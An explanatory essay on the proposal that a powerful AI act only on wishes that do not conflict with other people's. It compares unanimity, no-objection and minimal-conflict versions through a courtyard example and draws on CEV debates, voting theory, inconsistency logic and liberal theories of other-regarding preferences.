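# Limiting an AI to wishes that do not conflict with other people's

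## The proposal and where it came from

One proposal for making a very powerful AI serve everyone, and not just its owners, is that it should satisfy only wishes that do not conflict with anyone else's. Where some conflict is unavoidable, it should choose whatever conflicts least. The idea took shape in the debate over coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a goal for advanced AI that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Voting theorists had already encountered many of the proposal's problems, as had liberal philosophers trying to separate one person's business from another's.

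The proposal responds to the problem that people want different things, and an AI able to shape everyone's future will act on some of those wants and not others. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of Yudkowsky's idea, begins with common reactions to the question of what a superintelligence should do. The first is that nobody can give everyone what they want, so whoever picks the rule for combining people's wants decides for everyone else.

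The Condorcet criterion, one of the more careful forms of majority rule, is to choose the option that beats every other in one-to-one votes, if there is one. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg considers an AI that follows this criterion in a population where 51 per cent agree about everything. Whatever that bloc likes best wins every vote, so the other 49 per cent have no influence unless the bloc cares about them. Adding up the strength of people's preferences instead gives the power to those who feel most strongly or to whoever chose the scale. Limiting the AI to wishes that do not conflict with other people's is an attempt to avoid this problem by having it act only where there is nobody to override.

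The vocabulary comes from an everyday example on Arbital in which a friend asks you to fetch some orange juice from the refrigerator. She ranks orange juice above lemonade and lemonade above nothing, and each such ranking of one outcome above another is a preference. Her request is a wish, meaning a preference treated as a demand. A wish corresponds to the set of outcomes that would satisfy it, here all those in which she gets orange juice. You find only lemonade in the refrigerator, so you can't satisfy her wish, but you bring her the lemonade because you know she would ask for it if she could see the shelf. You have acted on her extrapolated preference, which is what she would prefer with more knowledge, more thought and better self-understanding. Your friend lacked only a fact, but in another Arbital example, somebody wants revenge on a rival family and would give it up after a long talk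 about what revenge does to civilisations. Extrapolating that person's preference means supplying arguments as well as facts, which is much more presumptuous.

### Three versions of the restriction

Under the unanimity version, the AI does only what everyone wants. Under the no-objection version, it satisfies any wish that nobody would prefer to see unsatisfied. Under the minimal-conflict version, when some conflict is unavoidable, it chooses the option that scores lowest on a measure of conflict. These versions all sound like a rule against interfering with other people, so it is easy to switch between them mid-argument, but the AI would act differently under each even in a very small world.

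Ruth, Karim and Lotte share a courtyard and an AI that can alter anything in it. The drain floods, and all three want it repaired. Ruth wants her front door painted green, and the other two don't care what colour it is. The courtyard lamp is currently on. Ruth and Karim like it on at night, but Lotte, whose bedroom faces it, wants it off, and she minds the light more than either of them would mind the dark.

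The AI repairs the drain under every version of the proposal, but the versions differ on the door. Ruth wants it painted green, and the other two don't care. An AI that needs unanimity leaves the door alone, because only Ruth wants it painted. An AI that needs only the absence of objections paints it. The minimal-conflict version also paints it, since a green door frustrates nobody and the old colour frustrates Ruth.

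People also disagree about whether the lamp should be on. The unanimity version gives the AI nothing to do because neither wish is shared by everyone, and the no-objection version gives it nothing to do because each wish has an opponent. The lamp therefore stays on, and Ruth and Karim get their way only because it was on when the AI arrived. Only the minimal-conflict version requires a decision, which the AI can't make without a measure of conflict. If it minimizes the number of people left frustrated, the lamp stays on, since that frustrates one person instead of two. If it minimizes the frustration of whoever is left most frustrated, it turns the lamp off.

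The no-objection version permits everything the unanimity version does, since nobody opposes a wish that everybody shares. It also permits wishes that some people are indifferent to, as long as nobody opposes them. Most of what anyone wants concerns matters that almost nobody else has heard of, so requiring every living person to want it too would rule out practically all of ordinary life. The no-objection version would allow nearly all of it, though one person's dislike of green doors would be enough to rule them out.

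### "Cohere rather than interfere"

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a superintelligent AI should do once its builders had solved the technical problem of giving it any stable goal. He proposed that it act on what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to who they would like to be, and had done more of their growing up together. The AI would act only where this extrapolation converges and "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere".

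Extrapolation removes some conflicts before anyone looks for coherence. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it altogether. The extrapolated Fred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. This removes the conflict with Steve's wish to live without anyone having to weigh the two wishes against each other.

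*Coherent Aggregated Volition* (Goertzel, 2010) retells the story with a marriage in place of the murder. Fred wants to marry Susie, but deep inspection shows that she reminds him of his mother and that a wiser Fred would call it off. Goertzel, an AI researcher, expected most people to be extremely wary of a machine that overruled them on such grounds, and that seems right. Any version of the restriction that relies on extrapolated wishes to reduce conflict must justify overruling Fred about the marriage as well as the murder.

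Yudkowsky's test for wishes that still differ after extrapolation is a matter of degree. Coherence rises as more people actively agree and falls as more actively disagree, and it is higher when the feeling behind a wish is stronger or the philosophy behind it is more settled. Opposition counts for less when it is "muddled", Yudkowsky's word for a preference that contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. In the paper's example, a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. The test is therefore neither majority rule nor unanimity, and a few people with a mild objection would not block a wish.

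A second rule limits the AI's influence, meaning how far it may act on whatever coherence it finds. The AI needs less consensus to prevent something than to bring something about, and it needs more consensus the narrower the future it would steer people into. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where people's volitions are too chaotic to read, a young AI should leave the question pending, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

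The rule on influence looks like an ancestor of the no-objection version, since in both a "no" weighs more than a "yes". But preventing something can require the AI to act against someone's wishes. An AI that protects the cheesecakes has to stop the person who wanted to smash one, and that person presumably objects. If prevention needs little consensus, a fairly small group with strong feelings can have the AI restrain everybody else. Whether that is a merit or a danger depends on what the group wants to prevent. Arbital gives the attractive example that a minority who care intensely about animals should be able to block cruelty that hardly anyone else gains much from, but a minority who care as much about green doors could appeal to the same rule.

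The paper records that Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules two days after the first draft. He concluded that he had confused the question of what would make a pleasant world to live in with the question of what process should start things off. The main job of the starting process is to find out what humanity wants and then, if humanity so wishes, to replace itself. He moved the rules on coherence and influence to the first question and called them "auxiliary dynamics", which might appear in the starting process only if they did no harm there. He worried that if every change needed broad agreement, including a change to the agreement rule itself, people could be stuck with the programmers' first attempt. He also rejected an AI that grants each individual their own wish, at least as a starting point, because he thought a collective arrangement could turn into an individual one but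 not the reverse. The 2004 paper is therefore both a source for the restriction and an early argument against making it permanent.

Arbital's later account keeps the core of the idea. If nearly everybody would want not to be turned into paperclips, the AI should prevent that, but if people's wishes about pizza toppings never converge, it should not interfere with the toppings. In another example on the same page, two people ask for juice and you can carry only one kind. The best choice is a juice they both like. If there is none, the next best is one that one person likes and the other feels lukewarm about, with something like a coin flip to settle who wins. The pizza example calls for abstention because people can each order their own, while the juice example calls for minimal conflict because they have to share. How often the AI can abstain therefore depends on how many choices people can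 make separately.

### From coherence to intersection

All this assumes that extrapolated wishes cohere to some useful extent. The *SIAI CV critique*, a response to Yudkowsky's proposal, questions this assumption. (SIAI is the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's employer, and CV is "collective volition".) The critique argues that a prediction of what people would come to want is a probability distribution over possible futures, and that there may be no single collective volition that holds across all of them.

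Goertzel proposed looking for the nearest thing to convergence instead of waiting for it. Coherent aggregated volition starts from the goals and beliefs people actually have. The AI then searches for one set of goals and beliefs that is logically consistent, compact, well supported by evidence and as similar as possible, on average, to everybody's own. Goertzel preferred a direct search to step-by-step improvement because of experiments with a probabilistic reasoning system. Repairing an inconsistent set of beliefs one belief at a time sometimes produced a set very different from the original, even when there was a consistent set much like it.

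This is a forerunner of the minimal-conflict version, with distance from people's goals in place of conflict, and Goertzel was candid about how much it leaves open. One open choice is the kind of average. A *p*-th-power average raises each person's number to the power *p*, takes the mean, and then takes the *p*-th root. In the courtyard example, suppose Lotte's frustration with the lamp on is 3, and Ruth's and Karim's with it off is 2 each. With *p* = 1, the ordinary average, leaving the lamp on scores 3/3 = 1 and turning it off scores 4/3, so it stays on. With *p* = 2, the scores are √(9/3), about 1.73, and √(8/3), about 1.63, so it goes off, even though nobody's wishes have changed. Goertzel regarded this dependence on parameters as a feature, and expected different groups to argue for different settings. But this means that people who disagree about whose wishes should prevail will disagree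 about *p* instead.

The restriction in its purest form turned up in 2012, in a comment thread on LessWrong, a forum where people had been arguing about CEV for years. One participant held that people's goals plainly conflict and asked why anyone should expect them to converge. Another answered by separating a strong claim from a weak one. Write CEV(*P*) for the extrapolated volition of a single person *P*. The strong claim is that there is one *X* such that CEV(*P*) = *X* for every living person. If that fails, there may still be something in the intersection

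*Y* = ⋂ CEV(*P*), taken over all living people *P*,

and the AI would do well to pursue *Y* while interfering as little as possible with other things, "whatever this means".

The formula can be read in two ways. If each person's volition is a list of wishes, *Y* contains the wishes that appear on everybody's list, which in the courtyard means only the drain. If it is instead the set of outcomes in which that person gets everything they wish for, Ruth's set contains only outcomes with the lamp on and Lotte's only outcomes with it off, so *Y* is empty. Without the lamp, *Y* would contain outcomes that include the green door, which only Ruth asked for. The commenter seems to have meant something like the list, and said they would be content with an AI that removed threats to humanity's survival and did nothing more until everyone's extrapolated volition agreed on it.

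The sceptic replied that this would leave the AI doing almost nothing, and doubted that even survival would have unanimous support, since some religious believers look forward to the end of the world. The proposer answered that those believers are mistaken about the facts and that extrapolation would correct them. That may be true, but it shows how heavily the intersection depends on extrapolation to contain anything.

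The larger problem is the parenthetical phrase "interfering the least", which governs everything outside *Y*, and that is nearly everything people do. For the lamp, least interference might mean not touching the switch, frustrating the fewest people, or keeping other people's light out of Lotte's bedroom. A harder case came up in the thread, in which somebody builds a second AI with fewer scruples. If the first AI stops them, it interferes with a person who has not yet harmed anyone, and if it doesn't, it may soon become irrelevant. The proposer said at first that the original AI would leave the newcomer alone, and later that it would dismantle the newcomer once everybody, presumably including its builder, agreed that it was bad. The two participants also argued about a case where 80 per cent of people want to kill the other 20 per cent and there is no consensus for stopping them. The restriction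 is incomplete until someone defines what counts as interference, and compared with what.

### Why people find it attractive

Part of the appeal of this incomplete rule is its impartiality. Yudkowsky did not want programmers to count for more than anyone else, and he proposed testing advice about what an AI should do by removing the adviser's own name before reading it. Someone who thinks he should own the world then has nothing left to recommend. Yudkowsky also imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are brilliant, cautious and afraid of ruining the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would want an atheist American Jew to follow if he were building the AI. "Implement the Qur'an" is useless, because he would never do it. They could get him to accept advice to include the whole world, and by their own reasoning they should follow it too. Acting only on wishes that nobody opposes takes impartiality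 further than CEV does, because any one person can block a wish, however many others support it.

The proposal also appeals because it is modest. In an Arbital thought experiment, the ancient Greeks tell a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle. Builders who suspect that their own values may be as mistaken have reason to like an AI that acts only where nobody would object. They would still make mistakes, but more of those mistakes would be failures to help.

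Another hope is that people who disagree about values can agree early on a procedure. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but can still agree on how to measure it. Before anyone knows what the procedure will output, Alice has no good argument to put to Carol for extrapolating Alice's wishes and leaving out Bob's. Including everyone is the obvious option to agree on, and people who have agreed on it have less reason to race each other to build their own AIs.

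A reader commenting beneath the Arbital page disputes this last point. Equal weight for every living person is only one candidate. Others would weight people by their present influence, or include animals, the dead or future generations, and none is so clearly best that supporters of the rest would give up their own. Equal weights would also sharply cut the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the plan needs. The restriction handles part of this better than CEV does, because under the unanimity and no-objection versions everyone holds a veto, which works the same whatever its holder's weight. The minimal-conflict version still needs weights. But somebody still has to decide who gets a veto, and each addition can only shrink the list of things the AI may do. As the sceptic in the LessWrong thread saw, a team that expects very little from the intersection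 of everyone's wishes has a strong reason to build an AI for itself and its friends.

The commenter on Arbital granted that an AI might make the world rich enough to satisfy everyone who just wants a happy, normal life. But the commenter argued that many people also have preferences about the world at large, and that these are "almost necessarily in tension" because acting on one uses resources that could have served another. On that view, nearly every ambitious wish conflicts with someone else's. The restriction would then leave an AI very little to do, unless competition for resources should not count as a conflict.

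## What it means for two preferences to conflict

Whether competition for resources counts as a conflict depends on which of two reasonable definitions of conflict one uses. Under the first, two people's wishes conflict if they cannot both come true. Under the second, they conflict if the two people rank the same two outcomes in opposite orders. The definitions are easy to confuse, but they give different answers in ordinary cases.

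### Wishes that no outcome can satisfy

Let *F* be the set of feasible outcomes, meaning those the AI can actually bring about. The wishes *W*₁, …, *W*ₙ, each treated as a set of outcomes, conflict relative to *F* when no feasible outcome lies in all of them:

*F* ∩ *W*₁ ∩ … ∩ *W*ₙ = ∅.

*Voting in agreeable societies* (Berg, Norine and colleagues, 2008) uses sets like these to study elections in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. One of its examples is a household thermostat, where each person's set is a range of comfortable temperatures. Suppose Ruth, Karim and Lotte share a heating system as well as a courtyard. Ruth is comfortable from 18 to 21 degrees, Karim from 20 to 23 and Lotte from 19 to 20.5. Anything from 20 to 20.5 suits them all, so their wishes don't conflict. But if the thermostat has only three settings, 19, 21 and 23, none of them suits both Karim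 and Lotte, so their wishes conflict even though their preferences haven't changed.

Software engineers use a stricter version of this definition to find clashes between the goals they set for a system. *ACoRe* (Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) counts a group of goals as conflicting only if dropping any one of them would make the rest consistent. This excludes goals that don't contribute to the clash. Without that condition, Ruth's wish for a green door would be part of a conflict whenever somebody listed it alongside the temperatures Karim and Lotte want.

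The controller for a pump in a mine should keep the pump on when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. These goals conflict only when high water and methane occur together, so an engineer could run the system for years without noticing a problem. Whether two wishes conflict can therefore depend on the circumstances as well as on what the AI is able to do.

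### Rankings that disagree

A set of acceptable outcomes treats everything in it as equally good, whereas a ranking records which outcomes a person prefers. Two people conflict over outcomes *x* and *y* when one ranks *x* above *y* and the other ranks *y* above *x*. Removing these conflicts leaves a partial ordering, in which *x* ranks above *y* only if everyone ranks it above *y*.

Suppose the AI can do something with an empty corner of the courtyard, and the three neighbours rank the options like this:

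| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | pear tree | bench | pond | bare gravel |
| Karim | bench | pear tree | pond | bare gravel |
| Lotte | pear tree | pond | bench | bare gravel |

Everyone ranks gravel last and the tree above the pond, which settles four of the six pairs. The other two are unsettled because Karim disagrees with the others about the tree and the bench, and Lotte disagrees about the bench and the pond. An AI that followed the shared ordering would never choose the pond or the gravel, since everyone prefers the tree to both, but it would have no basis for choosing between the tree and the bench. If the corner already held a pond, all three people would welcome a tree in its place, but Lotte would object to a bench.

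Now suppose each neighbour would accept either of their top two options. All three would accept the tree, so their wishes don't conflict, even though Karim still ranks the bench above it. Two people's wishes can't conflict unless their rankings do, as long as each wish could come true on its own and neither person rejects an outcome while accepting one they like less. If Ruth's and Karim's wishes can't both come true, they rank an outcome that satisfies only Ruth and an outcome that satisfies only Karim in opposite orders. Conflicts between rankings are therefore much more common, and an AI that had to avoid them would do much less.

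### Three people and two seats

Wishes can conflict as a group even when no two of them conflict. Suppose a courtyard has two seats, and Ruth, Karim and Lotte each want one for the same evening. Any two of these wishes can be granted together, but not all three. An AI that checked the wishes only in pairs would find no conflict and approve all three.

On the same evening, any two of the neighbours conflict over how they rank some outcomes, although none of their wishes conflict. For example, Ruth would rather she and Lotte sat than Karim and Lotte, while Karim prefers the reverse.

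If every two people's thermostat ranges overlap at some available setting, then some setting suits everybody. The person with the highest lower limit and the person with the lowest upper limit share a setting, and that setting falls within everyone else's range too. This is the simplest case of Helly's theorem, a result about overlapping shapes, and it depends on the options lying along a line. *Approval Voting in Product Societies* (2017) includes a case where the options lie on a circle, and each pair of three voters agrees on something but no option suits all three. The same can happen with the hours of the day. If Ruth can have the plumber in between midnight and 9 a.m., Karim between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., and Lotte between 4 p.m. and 1 a.m., every two of them share an hour but all three do not. Berg and colleagues note that the same thing can happen when options vary along two dimensions.

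### Which wishes are the non-conflicting ones?

Logicians have an older version of the seats problem, about what to conclude from information that contradicts itself. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the information becomes useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes a more cautious approach from Rescher and Manor in 1970, reasoning from maximal consistent subsets. A consistent subset is maximal if adding any other statement from the original list would make it inconsistent.

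A set of wishes is compatible if some feasible outcome satisfies all of them. A compatible set is maximal if adding any other wish on the list would make it incompatible. If Ruth, Karim and Lotte each want one of the two seats, there are three maximal sets: Ruth and Karim, Karim and Lotte, or Ruth and Lotte. *Equipping sequent-based argumentation with defeasible assumptions* (2018) gives a logical example with the same structure, the statements "*p*", "if *p* then *q*" and "not *q*". Any two of these are consistent, but all three together are not. So "the non-conflicting wishes" can refer to several sets, and the restriction gives the AI no way to choose between them.

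Choosing the largest maximal set gives a single answer only when one set is larger than all the others. This happens in an example from *Inference of Abstraction for a Unified Account of Symbolic Reasoning from Data* (2024), where the statements are "rain", "wet", "if rain then wet" and "not wet". One maximal set has three statements and the other two have two each. It doesn't happen with the seats, where every maximal set has two wishes. Size also depends on how people write their lists. Benferhat, Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Argumentative inference in uncertain and inconsistent knowledge bases*, point out that a smaller set can have a logically equivalent version with more statements. If Ruth splits her wish to sit into one wish for the first half of the evening and another for the second, the largest sets all include her wishes.

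Alternatively, the AI could keep only the wishes that belong to every maximal set. Benferhat and colleagues show that this core contains exactly the items that are in no minimal conflict. A conflict is minimal if removing any one of its members would resolve it. If a wish is part of a minimal conflict, the other members are compatible, so some maximal set contains them and leaves the wish out. Conversely, if a maximal set leaves a wish out, adding the wish would create a minimal conflict that includes it. The core contains the wish to have the drain repaired but no wish for a seat, so an AI that acted only on the core would repair the drain and do nothing about the seats.

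The core can be empty even when people's wishes nearly fit together. *Semantics for Probabilistic Inference* (2013) discusses a lottery with a million tickets and, for each ticket, the statement that it will not win. A similar case arises when exactly one of a million people has to do an unpleasant job that all of them want to avoid. The AI could satisfy 999,999 of them, but each person's wish is missing from one of the million maximal sets, so none of the wishes is in the core.

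A middle course is to accept whatever follows from every maximal set. Suppose Ruth wants the bench painted green and Karim wants it painted red. Neither wish is in the core, but the bench ends up painted either way. This approach is sensible for beliefs, since two witnesses who disagree about the colour of a car still give good evidence that there was a car. It is riskier for wishes, because Ruth may prefer bare wood to red paint, in which case an AI would misunderstand her if it concluded that they both want the bench painted.

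Picking one maximal set satisfies more wishes than keeping the core does, but it requires information beyond which wishes are compatible. *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (2024) describes an example from Rescher. Suppose we believe that Bizet was French, that Verdi was Italian and that compatriots share a nationality, and somebody asks us to assume that the two were compatriots. We have to give up one of these beliefs. We would keep the meaning of "compatriot", but we have no reason to give up one composer's nationality rather than the other's. Rescher's method sorts premises into ranked categories and accepts as many as possible from the top category down, but a person has to supply the ranking. For the seats, that person could reasonably base it on Lotte's bad knee or on who stood last time. The choice also comes up very often, because the number of maximal sets grows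 exponentially with the number of conflicts. Thirty separate disputes, each between two wishes, produce more than a billion maximal sets.

Carvalho and colleagues weaken goals instead of deleting them. Engineers can tell the mine pump to run when the water is high unless there is methane, or to stop for methane unless the water is high. Either repair makes the goals consistent, but the first leaves a risk of flooding and the second a risk of explosion. The paper's software searches for repairs that stay close to the original goals. It found several for each of 25 specifications, so someone still has to choose among them. The neighbours could also weaken their wishes by taking turns, so that each sits for two thirds of the evening. They would probably do this, but the AI would then be satisfying wishes that nobody had made.

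### Where conflicts come from

Ruth and Karim's conflict over the bench is logical. No outcome, feasible or not, makes the bench both green all over and red all over, so no amount of power would help the AI resolve it. The conflict over the seats is competition for a resource. Many outcomes would satisfy all three wishes for a seat, but every one of them includes a third seat.

Side effects can cause conflicts between people who want nothing from each other. Karim wants a dry cellar and Lotte wants to sleep, but the only available pump is loud. A quieter pump would satisfy them both. Conflict can also take the form of opposition, where one person wants another not to get what she wants. People often care how others live, so if Ruth wants a green door, Karim may want it not to be green, even though he never sees it. No invention could satisfy them both. In terms of sets, opposition looks the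 same as a logical conflict, because the outcomes Karim wants are exactly the ones Ruth doesn't. Builders who want their AI to treat opposition differently from other conflicts will have to consider what a preference is about, because they can't identify opposition from the overlap of sets alone.

A commenter beneath *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* proposed different rules for different kinds of conflict. One rule stops the AI from making resources unusable for groups that want to use them. Another covers harmful side effects. Under that rule, when groups' wishes conflict, the AI follows the moral rules the groups would endorse together if they were better informed and more consistent. But the proposal defines a group's idealised wishes as those on which its members agree, so if the groups still disagree about the moral rules, it gives the AI no way to settle the conflict.

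The 2022 post *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* illustrates how these kinds of conflict mix. It describes a hypothetical domestic robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's. One commenter replied that reducing conflict ultimately means reducing scarcity. A bigger house and a second robot would end many of this family's quarrels, but they wouldn't settle whether the teenager may stay out until three in the morning.

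Scarcity is also harder to avoid than it seems because of opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the same resources could have done. Suppose an AI has 100 hours of work to give this month, and three people have wishes that take 30 hours each. All three fit, but then a fourth person asks for something that takes 20 hours, which brings the total to 110. Dropping any one of the four wishes would bring the total back within the limit, so the four form a minimal conflict. The core contained three wishes before the fourth request and now contains none, even though nobody objects to what anybody else wants.

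Painting Ruth's door green takes the AI only a few hours. But somebody who wants to reduce animal suffering as far as possible could use every hour the AI has, and would rank an outcome where it spends those few hours on animals above one where Ruth gets her door. By the ranking definition, Ruth's wish then conflicts with that person's, even though that person has no interest in her door. One open-ended wish like this competes with almost every other wish. Builders can avoid this by not counting competition for resources as conflict, but then they need some other way to decide who gets the hours.

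### Description, technology and knowledge

So far each wish has had a definite set of outcomes, but people express wishes in words, and the same wish can be general or specific. Suppose a bowl holds a red apple and a green one. Ruth and Karim can both have what they want if she wants any apple and he wants the red one, but not if both want the red one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* gives the philosopher Quine's example of a man who wants a sloop but no particular sloop, only "relief from slooplessness". An AI has to find out which kind of wish each person has, and people have a reason to mislead it. If Ruth slightly prefers the red apple but admits that she would accept either, she gets the green one.

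People's desires are often more specific than the words they use to express them. In *Specifying Desires* (2012), Fiona wants to catch a fish, but a poisoned minnow would not satisfy her, because she wants one that would make a meal. *Getting what you want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown 2019) argues for a similar conclusion from how people behave. Millie says truthfully that she wants to drink milk, but the only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she leaves it there. People are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires, so Millie's desire can't be one that any milk would satisfy. If that is right, an AI that takes people literally will count too many outcomes as satisfying their wishes, and so will judge some wishes compatible when they conflict. It might decide that Fiona's wish is compatible with a neighbour's wish to keep all the edible fish, because she could still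 catch the poisoned minnow.

How wishes are bundled also affects whether they conflict. If Ruth and Karim list "the bench is green" and "the bench is red", neither wish is in the core. If both also list "the bench is painted" as a separate wish, that wish is in the core. Whether they should list it separately depends on whether each would want the bench painted even in the other's colour, which the AI can't tell from the wording alone.

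New technology removes some conflicts by enlarging *F*. If the wishes stay the same, this can never create a conflict of the first kind, because any outcome that satisfied everyone before is still available. But it can create conflicts between rankings, because people can disagree about how each new option compares with the others. For example, neighbours who can't control the weather don't have to choose between a dry day for one family's wedding and rain for another's wilting beans, but they would if they had an AI that could make it rain.

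Learning the truth can also create a conflict or end one. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, which is in box B. Suppose Susie asks for box B because she has guessed correctly. Their requests are compatible until Fred learns where the diamond is, and then both want box B. If both had asked for box A, Susie for the diamond and Fred because he liked the box, the truth would have ended their conflict, because Susie would have switched to box B.

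*CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that extrapolation will mostly make conflicts worse. Whether someone is a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist or a libertarian has very little bearing on how they treat people day to day, more on how they vote, and most on how they would redesign the universe, where one person's ideal may be terrible for another. Extrapolation includes what people wish they were like, so according to the post it should bring out these differences. The post suggests combining people's volitions before extrapolating them. One commenter replied that people have grown more cooperative over history, so extrapolating first should help. Another commenter said elsewhere that social pressure makes behaviour converge quickly and values much more slowly. The post's evidence is a handful of stereotypes, so it can't show how often extrapolation creates conflict. But the worry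 fits the idea of opportunity cost, because a plan for the whole universe, unlike an everyday wish, leaves no room for what other people want.

One person's wishes can also conflict with each other. Karim wants to keep every evening free, but he also wants to join a choir that rehearses on Tuesday evenings. This can affect other people, even though the restriction concerns only conflicts between different people's wishes. If the AI represents Karim by the set of outcomes in which he gets everything he wants, that set is empty, so its intersection with everyone else's is empty too, and the AI can do nothing for anyone. Listing his wishes separately avoids this, because Karim then has two maximal sets of compatible wishes.

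For such cases, Yudkowsky advises keeping the core and not picking a set. In a remark quoted on LessWrong's page on CEV, he explains that "coherent" was never a promise that an extrapolated volition would be coherent, even for one person. The AI should act only on the coherent parts. Where a person's volition could settle in several places, the AI should keep acceptable routes open and not make the decision itself. In Karim's case, it would neither enroll him in the choir nor fill up his Tuesdays, though this keeps both options open only until somebody else takes the last place in the choir.

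## Preferences about how other people live

Ruth prays every morning in her own flat. Karim thinks her religion is false and harmful, and he would rather she stopped. He can't hear her through the wall, so her prayers affect him only in that he knows about them. The builders of a restricted AI have to decide whether his preference conflicts with her wish.

If it does, the no-objection version forbids the AI from helping Ruth pray, or helping anyone do anything that somebody else dislikes hearing about. *The Traditional Interpretation*, a page on John Stuart Mill's liberalism at The Victorian Web, borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff. To a devout Calvinist or a principled vegetarian, the mere presence of a Catholic or a meat-eater may hurt as much as a blow to the face. If that kind of distress counts, almost nothing worth doing concerns only the person who does it.

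If Karim's preference doesn't count, the AI can help Ruth, but its builders have then decided that some preferences don't count. They need a theory for deciding which ones, and the people whose preferences they exclude won't regard the AI as neutral.

Karim's preference is other-regarding, which means it is about how someone else lives or fares. Such preferences can be kind or hostile, so a rule for ignoring some of them needs testing on both. For example, four people might have preferences about a man called Steve. A sadist wants Steve to suffer because it would give the sadist pleasure. Steve's mother wants him to be healthy and happy. An abolitionist who has never met Steve wants the planter enslaving him to set him free. A believer wants Steve, an atheist, to convert, to save him from hell. Most people would want an AI to ignore the sadist and listen to the mother and the abolitionist,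 but they would disagree about the believer.

Perhaps the minimal-conflict version doesn't need to ignore anyone, since Steve's suffering should outweigh the sadist's pleasure. The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being, in roughly this way. He argued that no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews so intensely that the desire could outweigh their suffering. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, replies that the desire doesn't have to be intense if enough people have it. If persecution takes 1,000 units of well-being from each victim and gives each persecutor one unit, it raises the total when there are more than 1,000 persecutors per victim. Chang adds that giving hostile preferences a reduced weight would not be enough. At one per cent of full weight, persecution would still raise the total if there were more than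 100,000 persecutors per victim. An AI that adds up satisfactions can only rule this out by giving these preferences no weight.

### Mill and the purse

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill wrote that there is "no parity" between a person's feeling for his own opinion and the feeling of someone who is offended at his holding it, just as there is none between an owner's desire to keep a purse and a thief's desire to take it. By this argument, Karim's offence at Ruth's religion should not be weighed against her attachment to it. He may still dislike her religion and argue with her about it, but his dislike gives nobody a reason to stop her.

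Mill held that society may use force against people only to prevent harm to others, and that a person's own good, "either physical or moral", is not a sufficient reason. So the sadist has no more claim to Steve's suffering than a thief has to Steve's purse. The believer may try to persuade Steve but can't have the AI compel him, and the same applies to Steve's mother once he is an adult. The abolitionist gets what he wants, but mainly because slavery harms Steve, which would be reason enough to free him even if nobody else had ever heard of him.

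Mill's comparison works only if we already know whose purse it is. The political theorist Goodin (2010) describes the difficulty in *Laundering preferences*, an essay first published in 1986. If an act is private only when it affects nobody else, no acts are private. Mill avoided this by defining private acts as those that don't damage certain interests which we ought to treat as rights. But then we can't use the idea of a private act to work out what rights people have. This hardly matters when Ruth prays in her own flat. Her front door is also her own, but it faces a courtyard that Karim crosses every day, and an AI can't use Mill's comparison to decide whether the look of the courtyard is up to her or to all three neighbours.

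### Excluding malice

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, proposed a filter that doesn't require deciding what belongs to whom. He would leave out "antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" when calculating how well off a society is. Chang explains that Harsanyi excludes them because a utilitarian gives weight to other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them. Goodwill towards a sadist can't oblige anyone to help him hurt Steve. Harsanyi would exclude only the hostile part of the sadist's personality. The sadist remains a member of the moral community, and his wishes for food, company and a dry cellar count like anyone else's.

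Under this filter the mother's preference counts, because Harsanyi includes love of family and friends among what he calls personal preferences. He leaves moral preferences out of the calculation. The abolitionist's preference therefore counts if he wants Steve freed out of sympathy, but not if he wants it on principle. It is strange to treat two people differently when they want the same thing for Steve.

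The believer is a harder case because he bears Steve no malice and loses sleep over the thought of Steve in hell. His preference passes the filter, and under the no-objection version it would stop the AI from helping Steve do anything that the believer thinks will send him there. Karim's preference also passes if he dislikes Ruth's praying because he is worried about her. Much disapproval is sincere and well meant, so excluding malice leaves most of the original dilemma unresolved.

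The computer scientist Stuart Russell applies Harsanyi's idea to AI in *Human Compatible* (2019) and adds a useful complication. Let *w*ᴀ and *w*ʙ be the well-being of Alice and Bob considered separately, and let *c* be how much Alice cares about Bob. Her overall happiness is then *w*ᴀ + *c* × *w*ʙ. If *c* is negative, she gains from Bob's misery, and Russell thinks designers could reasonably have a machine ignore that part of her preferences. But Alice may also feel envy when Bob is better off than she is, and pride when she is better off than Bob. If *e* and *p* are the strengths of these feelings, her happiness is

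*w*ᴀ + *c* × *w*ʙ − *e* × (*w*ʙ − *w*ᴀ) + *p* × (*w*ᴀ − *w*ʙ) = (1 + *e* + *p*) × *w*ᴀ + (*c* − *e* − *p*) × *w*ʙ.

Suppose *c* is 0.3, *e* is 0.3 and *p* is 0.2. Alice is fond of Bob, but her happiness is 1.5 × *w*ᴀ − 0.2 × *w*ʙ. She therefore ranks outcomes in the same order as a mild sadist who feels no envy or pride and has a *c* of about −0.13. A machine that inferred her preferences from her choices between such outcomes couldn't distinguish her from the sadist.

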